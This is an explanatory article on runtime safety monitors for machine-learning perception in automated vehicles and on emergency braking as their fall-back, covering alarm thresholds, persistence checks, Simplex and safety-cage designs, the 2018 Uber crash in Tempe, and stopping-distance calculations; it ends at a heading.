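# Emergency braking as the response to a safety monitor's alarm

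## What are a safety monitor and a fall-back?

A safety monitor is a component that watches another part of a running machine and raises an alarm when that part seems to be wrong or when a hazard is near. The alarm signals that the system should stop relying on its normal behaviour. The fall-back is what the system then does instead. On a road vehicle, the usual fall-back is emergency braking, which is braking at or near the limit of the tyres' grip, normally to a standstill.

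Monitors come from dependability engineering, which aims to build systems that keep working despite their own faults. Older monitors apply simple rules to simple sensors. A factory robot, for example, measures the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser and stops if that distance shrinks to its braking distance. Machine learning complicates this, because nobody can write such a rule for the raw pixels of a camera image.

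A self-driving car is travelling through a city at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. Its perception system uses cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to produce a description of the surroundings. As part of that system, a neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images. The driving controller uses the description to determine how to steer, accelerate and brake. If the network overlooks a woman stepping off the kerb, the description shows an empty road, so the controller doesn't brake for her.

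### Why the network can be confidently wrong

The network learns from labelled example images, and no engineer writes down what a pedestrian is. For each thing it classifies, a typical network computes a raw score *z* per class and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. The share of class *i* is e^(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes. If a patch of the image scores 5 for "background" and 1 for "pedestrian", softmax gives 98% for background.

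That 98% depends only on the gap between the two scores. The formula doesn't check whether the patch resembles the training data, and the percentages add up to 100 whatever the camera records. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes softmax as a mere normalisation that often produces overconfident predictions. Its example is a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs, so every answer available to the network is wrong. The dog is an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data used for training. A pedestrian in a winter coat is a milder case for a network trained only on people in summer clothes.

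A missed pedestrian is even harder to notice from the confidence values. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence value, so a pedestrian it misses has no box and no low value to raise suspicion. Checks on the computer itself do not help either. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) points out that a network can run without any error in its code or hardware and still give a wrong prediction.

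### What a monitor can watch

Some networks estimate their own uncertainty, for instance by processing the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. Most monitors, though, are separate components, and they can take their data from four places.

The first is the network's input. A common tool for checking it is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Researchers have used this method in a driving simulator to anticipate misbehaviour after a change of weather. However, the autoencoder may rebuild an image well that the pedestrian network handles badly, or the reverse, even if both were trained on the same images.

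A monitor can also use the network's internal activity. One simple version records which artificial neurons become active on the training images and raises an alarm when a pattern appears that it has not recorded. *LFA* (2026) combines several layers of an object detector to predict whether the detector has made an error in each frame. It predicted errors better than monitors that use a single layer. Monitors of this kind can fail when the detector's internal features look normal even though it has missed a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a separate, broadly trained model to catch such cases.

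Monitoring the network's output takes less computation. A pedestrian should not appear, vanish and reappear in successive frames of a video, so a monitor can treat flickering bounding boxes as a sign of error. With a second sensor, the monitor can also compare the network's output with that sensor's measurements. If the camera network labels a region as open road while the lidar measures a solid surface there, at least one of them is wrong.

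*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect rather than where they look: departure from the operating conditions the system was designed for, unfamiliar input, or an actual error of the model. The last two are different, though people often conflate them. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for error at best. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) retells the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. The input is new and the network's uncertainty may rise, but the ceiling's colour has no bearing on collisions.

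### Two kinds of alarm

For the choice of a fall-back, the most important difference between alarms is what they tell the system about the danger.

One kind of alarm means that there is an obstacle ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the function in production cars that brakes when it detects an obstacle on a collision course, uses this kind of alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes rule-based monitors that also use it, triggering the brakes when an object comes within a set distance. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a more elaborate monitor, which calculates the corridor that the car's body will sweep along its planned path and checks for lidar returns inside it. Normally, the monitor brakes only after several scans have shown something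 in the critical zone. It skips this wait when an obstacle is very near and takes up a large enough part of the car's path.

This alarm comes with a position, and the danger is that the car will reach it. Braking prevents this or at least lowers the speed of the impact. The same sensor can then show that the gap has stopped shrinking.

The other kind of alarm means that the system's perception can no longer be relied on. For example, low sun might strike the camera and push the autoencoder's reconstruction error past its threshold. The alarm may be justified, but it doesn't identify an object or a position. The network might have missed a pedestrian in the lane or detected one who isn't there, or the street might be empty.

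Braking in response to this alarm relies on several assumptions. It is the right response if the danger, if there is one, is in front of the car, if slowing down reduces it, if no vehicle is following too closely, and if the car stops in an acceptable place. These conditions often all hold in a city at 50 km/h, so braking is a sensible default there, but the alarm itself provides no evidence for any of them. The design of *AutoAgent0* (2026), a control program for automated driving, illustrates the problem. A recovery path must pass verification before the car may follow it. When no path passes, the program brakes, but the braking doesn't have to meet the same threshold. The paper acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a verified path.

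The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. A monitor that predicts that the detector has missed a person gives the system more information than a general warning about the image. Antonante and colleagues separate detecting a fault from identifying which component has failed, and the second step can make a vague alarm useful. If a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree about an object ahead, the disagreement alone shows only that something is wrong. If the system can also work out that the camera is at fault, it has an obstacle with a position, which is a direct reason to brake.

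### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

At every moment there are four possible outcomes, because the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, and the system either is heading for harm or is not.

| | Harm would follow without intervention | The system would have been safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm in time** | Correct alarm (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No alarm in time** | Missed detection (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

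*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, argues that an alarm is useful only while an effective intervention is still available. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the alarm comes when a pedestrian is two metres from the bumper, she is no better protected than if there had been no alarm.

Much of the research fills in this table differently, counting an alarm as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, whether or not the mistake mattered. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. If it doesn't, an alarm is a false alarm for the car even though this research counts it as a true positive. A good score for detecting the network's errors therefore doesn't show that a monitor's alarms are right for the car.

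The second count is also harder to make, since it depends on what would have happened without the alarm. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have prevented an injury. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an alarm is not false just because the intervention that followed it prevented a failure. In a simulator, researchers can run the same scene with and without the monitor and compare the results.

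In any monitor that compares a score with a threshold, a lower threshold catches more dangerous moments but also raises more false alarms. A common benchmark figure is the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% of good inputs causes one false alarm every two seconds on average. A designer could not connect such a monitor to the brakes without a further filter, such as a rule that an object must persist over several scans.

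The two errors are not equally serious. For safety-critical uses, Hodge and colleagues rank a low rate of missed detections above a good overall score, but they warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Each unnecessary stop reduces availability, the system's ability to carry on with its task. An automated car therefore cannot stop for everything that a laser senses. It should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and telling the two apart requires the same network that the monitor is meant to check.

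### Stopping or carrying on

A system is fail-safe if it responds to a failure by entering a safe state, which for a car usually means stopping. It is fail-operational if it keeps working after the failure, perhaps at reduced performance.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested what fail-safe behaviour achieves in CARLA, a driving simulator. A deliberate fault hid an obstacle in the car's own lane from the learned part of the system. Without a backup, the car hit the obstacle in every run. A separate safety layer made it brake, but it never finished its route, partly because the experiment ended each run once the car had come to a full stop. Still, in another example run, one design stalled after conservative emergency braking, while a variant completed the route safely by easing off the throttle.

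*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) aims at fail-operational perception. Several different AI models interpret the surroundings at the same time, a voting mechanism checks their outputs against each other, and the system merges those that pass. A backup path without AI fits simple shapes to clusters of sensor data, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Designers must build all of this and run it in parallel, whereas a fail-safe car needs little more than working brakes and a place to stop.

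### What happens after the alarm

Ferreira and colleagues found that in most studies of safety monitors the alarm is a basic flag, and that researchers usually do not investigate how the system should respond to it, for example by braking.

The responses their survey did find fall into three groups. The most widely used is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the faulty component. This is difficult for a car that relies on cameras, because even a simple controller has to locate pedestrians, and that takes a neural network. The second group tries to correct the prediction immediately. Software can remove fog or water drops from the image, a backup sensor can take over, or the system can give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" instead of an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck". These corrections work only if the system can identify what went wrong. The third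 group stores the suspicious images for retraining, which may improve future cars but does not help the current car avoid a pedestrian in front of it.

The survey concludes that complex systems that depend on vision often default to handing control back to a human driver or braking hard. It criticises both responses, because a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. However, the survey gives little evidence that these are the defaults. It cites one work for each, a driving study in simulation for the handover and a system for taxiing aircraft for the braking. It gives no count, so its conclusion is an expert judgement about the literature.

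Later surveys mostly support it. Hodge and colleagues also find that most research on out-of-distribution inputs examines the effect on the learned component and does not follow it through to the whole system. They name two possible responses to an alarm: a request to a human operator and a safe fall-back with reduced performance. Such fall-backs include more than emergency braking, and their review covers recent systems that use large pretrained models to select or generate one while the robot is running. Gao and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cover a still wider range, from modified commands and controlled slowing to learned recovery and cutting the power, but they mainly discuss robots that handle objects, so their survey is less informative about cars. Research on perception monitors still follows the old pattern. *LFA* mentions takeover requests and minimum risk manoeuvres, which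 bring a vehicle to a stable stop, as responses its alarms make possible, but it evaluates the monitor on how well it predicts the detector's errors.

In practice, systems seem to rely on humans even more. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 respondents described how their systems handle violations and errors. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%) and autonomous action (16%). These are probably shares of all answers given, because respondents could choose several answers and the figures for all options add up to roughly 100%. The sample is small and not limited to cars.

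Some recent work recommends that designers specify the response along with the alarm. Naveed and colleagues recommend that the requirements for a monitor state how to respond, although their examples (alerts, retraining and logging) suit a web service better than a car in traffic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is stricter and calls for designers to specify, for each condition that a monitor watches, the signal, the threshold, the required response, its deadline, and who or what has the authority to resolve the event.

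## How does an alarm become a brake command?

A monitor usually outputs a number, recalculated for every camera image or laser scan. Before the car brakes, software has to turn that number into an alarm, check that the alarm persists, resolve the conflict with a controller that is still commanding normal driving, and send a command to brakes that still work. Another rule determines when the brakes may release. Most of these steps take time, and at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second.

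### Scores, thresholds and persistence checks

The monitor gives each image an anomaly score, which in an autoencoder monitor is the reconstruction error. An error of 0.3 means little by itself, so the designer compares it with the errors on calibration images, which are ordinary images kept out of the training. In the lecture slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos computes the p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as high as the new image. If one calibration image in a hundred scores that high, the p-value is 0.01.

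If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.01, it will flag about 1% of ordinary images, as long as the drive resembles the calibration set. At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 360 false alarms an hour.

The usual remedy is a persistence check, which passes the alarm on only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. If the check requires three frames and false alarms are independent, the chance of a false trigger at any given frame is 0.01³, or one in a million. That makes 0.036 false triggers an hour, or about one in 28 hours of driving. The check delays the brake command by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres.

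Koutsoukos points out that a vehicle's successive sensor readings are correlated in time, so the frames are not independent. If low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, the sun will still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the overall rate stays at 1% but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. False alarms then come in about 36 bursts an hour. Of these, 81% last at least three frames, so the car would brake needlessly 29 times an hour, roughly 800 times the rate calculated for independent frames. To get back to 0.036 an hour, the designer would have to require 67 alarms in a row, which takes more than six seconds. A persistence check therefore works well against isolated glitches but badly against lasting disturbances, and designers can find out which dominate only by measuring how long false alarms last on recorded drives.

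The check also misses some real alarms. If a monitor detects a real hazard in 90% of frames, and its misses are independent, it detects the hazard in all of the first three frames only 73% of the time. A single missed frame resets the count. A more forgiving rule uses the share of samples in a recent sliding window that exceeded the threshold. Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, use this rule on a full-size automated racing car, so that a single spike does not stop the car and a single normal reading does not cancel an alarm.

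### Adding up the evidence

Both rules treat a frame as either alarming or not. They discard the information that one frame was slightly odd and another was wildly so. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps it. In the version that Koutsoukos gives, the detector maintains a running total *S*:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *M*ₜ₋₁ − δ)

Here *M* is the strangeness score of a frame and δ is an allowance that the detector subtracts from each score. The designer sets δ a little above the normal score, so the total keeps falling back to zero in ordinary driving. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ, then typically resets the total to zero.

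If the normal score is 1, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 6, one odd frame with a score of 5 lifts the total to 3, and the next three normal frames bring it back to zero. If the score settles at 4, the total grows by 2 per frame and passes the threshold after four frames. A single frame with a score of 9 lifts the total to 7 and triggers the alarm immediately. If the score alternates between 5 and 1, the total runs 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, so the alarm comes after the fifth frame. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would never respond to this alternating pattern. The detector therefore responds faster to stronger evidence, whereas a fixed frame count imposes the same delay however strong the evidence is.

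In the slides, *M* is itself a summary of several p-values. The autoencoder produces a number of slightly different reconstructions of each image, each reconstruction yields a p-value *p*ₖ, and the monitor combines them:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε *p*ₖ^(ε−1) dε

*M* rises as the p-values fall. With only one p-value, an unremarkable 0.5 gives *M* = 0.64 and a suspicious 0.01 gives about 4.5. Because the formula multiplies the terms, several small p-values together make *M* very large.

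Correlated frames remain a problem. If the sun shines into the camera for ten seconds, the total will climb the whole time. The designer still has to tune δ and τ on recorded data, and a higher threshold still delays the alarm.

### Simplex

Once an alarm has passed these filters, an arbitration rule selects which command goes to the brakes, the driving controller's or the fall-back's. The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that it began as a way of trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It combines a capable controller that engineers have been unable to verify with a simple, verified one. A decision module lets the capable controller drive and switches to the simple one when safety requires it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*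 (2025) describes this module as monitoring both the system's state and the capable controller's proposed actions. The module can therefore reject a dangerous action before the machine carries it out.

The difficult part is timing the switch to the simple controller. Full braking can save a car that is 40 metres from a wall but not one that is 4 metres away, so the switch must happen while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states for this purpose. No state in the set violates a safety limit, and from any of them the simple controller can keep the system in the set indefinitely. Because the decision module acts only once per time step, a common technique is to shrink the set by the furthest the state could move in one step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

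In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) derive a switching rule for a small simulated rover whose simple controller begins by braking as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop from speed *v* at maximum deceleration *a*, which comes to 20 cm at its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². The designers add a safety distance of 20 cm and another centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 cm away. Ten times a second, the decision module simulates the next step under the neural network's proposed command and switches to the simple controller if the resulting state would not be recoverable.

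While the simple controller is in charge, the network continues to compute commands that have no effect on the rover, and the system retrains it with a heavy penalty for each command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. The simple controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points. It produced an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before the retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, which makes the task easier than driving on a road. If a road car retrained its network while driving, the network in control would also no longer be the one the manufacturer tested.

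Simplex normally requires engineers to verify the simple controller in advance. This is feasible for a controller that brakes until stopped on a known surface with fixed obstacles, but much harder for a fall-back that steers among other vehicles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance verification. It proves that the resulting system is safe even when both controllers occasionally produce unsafe commands, and demonstrates this with groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks.

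All these proofs assume that the decision module knows the true state of the system. Phan and colleagues explicitly assume that both of their controllers have access to the full state. If an automated car's camera network misses a pedestrian and the decision module relies on the same network, the module computes that the nearest obstacle is far away and does not switch controllers. Simplex protects against bad decisions when perception is correct, but protecting against perception errors requires a monitor with other sources of information.

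### Safety cages

A complete change of controller is a drastic step when the driving controller is merely braking too gently. A software safety cage leaves the controller in place and limits what it can command. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, built one for a car that follows another on a motorway. A neural network outputs a single number *y* between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). The cage computes the least braking that the situation demands, and the car executes

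*y* = min(*y*ₙₙ, *y*ₛ꜀)

where *y*ₙₙ is the network's command and *y*ₛ꜀ is the cage's. Since braking has a negative sign, the minimum is always the harder braking of the two. If the network is already braking hard enough, the cage changes nothing.

The cage measures danger in two ways. Time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, and time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. If two cars are 15 metres apart and both travelling at 30 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, which suggests no danger, but the headway is half a second, which leaves almost no time to react if the car in front brakes.

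To test the cage, Kuutti and colleagues deliberately trained a small, weak network. It crashed six times in 10 hours of simulated driving because it began to accelerate when the car in front made an emergency stop, a situation that had not occurred in its training. With the cage, it did not crash. The cage changed 360 commands, a total of only 14.4 seconds of intervention in 10 hours. A larger network drove for 10 hours without triggering the cage. These results are encouraging for arbitration, but the network and the cage received the gap and the speeds directly, so the test did not cover cases where a camera misses the car in front.

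### Several monitors and three modes

Safety cages and the rover's decision module respond to a measured distance. *Connected Dependability Cage*, the architecture with several AI models and a voting mechanism, also has to act when its perception is in doubt. One of its monitors uses the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size to calculate a safe zone around the car, and compares the models' detections only inside this zone. Otherwise, harmless disagreements about distant objects would keep raising the alarm.

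*Connected Dependability Cage* reports two tests with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one, a box with a poster of a car stood on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model detected scattered points and assigned no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The architecture calls for a majority among the models, but the test car had only two, so there was no majority when they disagreed. In the other test, a person lay on the road. A second monitor, which detects scenes unlike the training data, flagged the posture as unfamiliar and also triggered an emergency stop. After retraining with the recorded images, the perception system recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car, which left the driving controller responsible for braking.

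The tests show that both monitors can trigger the brakes. They covered each monitor separately and provide no rates of missed detections or false alarms. The more ambitious response, in which the car switches to its non-AI perception path and keeps driving, has not yet been tested.

A car can have an intermediate response between normal driving and an emergency stop. Shan and colleagues' racing car has three modes: normal, degraded and emergency stop. In degraded mode, it drives more slowly and within tighter limits. In an emergency stop, it brakes immediately and keeps its heading as far as possible. The monitor behind these modes checks whether the car still has reliable estimates of its own position and speed, not whether there are obstacles. These estimates are vital for a vehicle that reaches 256 km/h.

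The rules for choosing a mode account for which sensors can replace each other. Satellite positioning and lidar can each locate the car, so losing one does not cause a stop, but losing both does. Losing the motion sensor or the wheel-speed signal also causes a stop. If only a dedicated speed sensor fails, the car continues in degraded mode. Other checks compare the speed readings with each other and each measurement with the value the car's software predicted. A moderate deviation leads to degraded mode, and a critical one in both position sources leads to a stop.

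When several checks respond at once, the most cautious mode applies. The safety cage's minimum follows the same principle. The principle is easy to justify because no check can override another that has detected a danger, but it also lets each added monitor stop the car by itself. If the monitors' errors are unrelated, their false alarms add up.

### A braking path of its own

The command still has to get from the software to the wheels. A fault that disables the driving controller may also disable the monitor if both depend on the same parts, so engineers try to give the braking path its own sensors, computer and energy source.

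Nesti and colleagues divided the sensors and software of a real rover, which drove along a corridor, between two isolated systems on one chip. The first holds the neural network, the camera and an internet connection, and the designers treat it as untrustworthy. The second holds the lidar, the monitor, the simple controller and the only connection to the motors. It has no internet access, and it uses no camera data because lidar measures distance directly, without a neural network. Every tenth of a second, it reduces the lidar measurements to three distances: ahead, 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. As the nearest obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed first to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally triggers a stop.

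When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor capped the speed where the walls were close, and the rover finished the course without stopping. The researchers had to set the side thresholds lower than the front ones because the corridor was only two metres wide, and more cautious values would have caused many false stops. The separation between the monitor and the network is also limited because they run on a single chip, so both fail if it loses power.

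In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues present a system, developed in Karlsruhe, that stops a car after a complete electrical failure, such as a lightning strike might cause. While the electronics work, they send a continuous "alive" signal that holds a valve shut. If the signal stops, the valve opens by itself and releases stored hydraulic pressure into the brakes. The loss of the signal serves as the alarm, so no component has to detect the failure and send a message.

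The car prepares its emergency stop while it is still working normally, because always using that pressure for full braking, though simplest, could cause a rear-end collision or make the tyres slide. At least four times a second, a planning unit calculates how hard the car should brake if everything failed in the next instant and sets a second valve accordingly. This valve holds its setting if the power fails. The setting is gentle when the road ahead is empty and a car is close behind, but it may be full braking during a left turn across oncoming traffic.

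The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move, and the failure could come during that time. When a car approaches a railway crossing, for example, the planned stop is at first before the tracks, and at some point the plan has to change to a stop beyond them. A failure halfway through the change would leave the car on the tracks. The design solves this with a third valve that switches to full braking while the setting changes. The planning takes so little computation that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, can do it eight times a second.

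The researchers installed the hydraulic part in a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, with anti-lock brakes and stability control switched off, as they would be in a real failure. For each combination of speed and valve setting, the stopping distances varied by less than 6 metres. That is accurate enough for planning on a dry straight road, although 6 metres is longer than most cars. They tested the planning unit only in simulation and had not yet built the lock meant to hold the steering wheel in place. The paper gives no estimate of how many crashes the system would prevent, but it shows that a car can still brake according to a plan after losing every onboard computer, provided the plan was set beforehand.

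### Releasing the brakes

The system also needs a rule for when to release the brakes. If it released them as soon as the score fell below the alarm threshold, a score hovering near the threshold would make the car alternate between braking and accelerating. A cumulative-sum detector that restarts from zero after each alarm would be worse, because its alarm would end one frame later. The system must therefore keep the alarm active until a separate condition clears it.

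In the original Simplex design, a person has to re-enable the capable controller. Phan and colleagues automate this step with two distance thresholds. At full speed, their rover brakes when the nearest obstacle is 41 cm away, but the network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The rover takes five time steps to cover the extra 40 cm at top speed, so the network cannot trigger the brakes again straight away. After the rover stops and before the network regains control, the simple controller turns the rover towards a free direction and drives it slowly enough to remain recoverable.

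The safety cage of Kuutti and colleagues has no such gap. It stops intervening as soon as the network brakes enough, which is reasonable for a cage that usually adds a little braking and rarely stops the car. The rover of Nesti and colleagues lifts its speed limits automatically when the path is clear, but a human operator has to acknowledge a safety stop before the network may drive again. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, a remote operator can take over when the car cannot resolve a problem, and control returns to the car only after the operator confirms it.

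The type of alarm explains much of this variety. A car that stops for an obstacle can move again once the obstacle has gone, but a car that stops because low sun made its perception doubtful is still facing the sun. Its alarm could persist indefinitely, so it needs a person or a second source of information to get moving again.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system computed in the last seconds before the crash. The case shows how each of the steps above can fail.

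The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the following sequence. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 72 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and neighbouring lane |
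| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The sensors thus detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, but the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It treated her as a new object with no past movement after each change, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's lane. A persistence count that resets to zero after one frame without an alarm has the same weakness. The changing labels were a sign that something was wrong with the perception, but the system reported no fault during the trip.

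The software gave pedestrians away from a crossing no explicit goal, so Smart Cities Dive was partly right to report that the programming did not allow for jaywalkers. However, the software could still predict their path from their movement if it consistently recognised them as pedestrians, and it never recognised Herzberg as one.

According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber's system identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, though Fortune (2018) gave 1.3 seconds, from the NTSB's preliminary report. The car was then about 24 metres from the pedestrian, and it did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, after the system detected an emergency. During the delay, the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human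 operator took over. The delay worked as a persistence check, and at 72 km/h the car covered 20 of the remaining 24 metres in that second.

After the delay, the car would brake if braking at up to 7 m/s² could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, without using the full 7 m/s² to soften the impact. Braking could also build up by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to prevent the collision within these limits. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s², with neither the delay nor the build-up limit, would have reduced the speed at impact to around 30 km/h. The actual speed was 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes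 that the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and AEB, but both were inactive while Uber's system was driving. Fortune cites Uber's explanation to the NTSB that this was meant to reduce erratic behaviour, which is a concern about how two systems should share control of the same brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Both reasons may be true. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

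That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was supposed to judge whether a danger was real and intervene if it was, but the system was designed to give no warning until the one-second suppression period had ended. This was about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. She would have had to notice Herzberg herself, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months earlier.

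The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. The NTSB calls long inattention "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have expected the operator, its last safeguard, to fail in this way.

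After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking functions available during automated driving and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also changed how the software used an object's tracking history. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but a car at 72 km/h covers 80 metres in four seconds, far more than any change to the emergency braking could have gained.

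## How much time and road does an emergency stop need?

In Tempe, Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on the car's speed, how well the tyres grip the road and the delay before the brakes act.

### From alarm to standstill

After the alarm, the car keeps its speed *v* for a delay *t* while the software processes the alarm and the brakes respond. It covers a distance of *v* × *t* in that time. It then slows at a deceleration *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The whole stop needs

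*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop if the brakes act after 0.5 seconds and then slow it at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 7 metres before the brakes act and 12 while braking. From 120 km/h, it needs 86 metres, 17 before the brakes act and 69 while braking. The braking distance is almost six times as long at 2.4 times the speed because it grows with the square of the speed. If a wet road limits the deceleration to 5 m/s², the totals rise to 26 metres from 50 km/h and 128 metres from 120 km/h.

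An alarm that comes too late for a full stop can still make the crash less severe. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h on the dry road and the obstacle is 15 metres away. The delay uses up 7 metres, which leaves 8 for braking. With a distance *s* left for braking, the impact speed is √(*v*² − 2*as*), or about 29 km/h here. By then the car has lost two thirds of its kinetic energy. On the wet road, it would hit the obstacle at 38 km/h. If the obstacle were less than 7 metres away, the car would hit it at full speed. A simulation in which the car stops instantly would count all three cases as prevented crashes.

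The latest useful alarm is the last one that can still prevent the crash. For a stationary obstacle, it comes when the distance to the obstacle equals the stopping distance. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time before impact, measured as if the car didn't brake:

*T* = *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Latest useful alarm before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 19 m | 1.4 s |
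| 50 km/h, wet | 26 m | 1.9 s |
| 120 km/h, dry | 86 m | 2.6 s |
| 120 km/h, wet | 128 m | 3.8 s |

If the obstacle is moving steadily in the same direction, the difference in speed replaces *v*. A car at 120 km/h approaching a lorry at 80 km/h needs only 1.2 seconds on a dry road, as long as the lorry doesn't brake.

Any extra delay, such as a persistence check, makes the latest useful alarm earlier by the same amount. Brakes also take time to build up force. If the deceleration rises evenly to its maximum, the effect is almost the same as adding half the build-up time to the delay. Uber's one-second suppression and 1.4-second build-up thus amounted to a delay of 1.7 seconds. At 72 km/h and a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the latest useful alarm for an obstacle that stayed in the lane would have come about 3.1 seconds before impact.

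### How many missed frames are too many?

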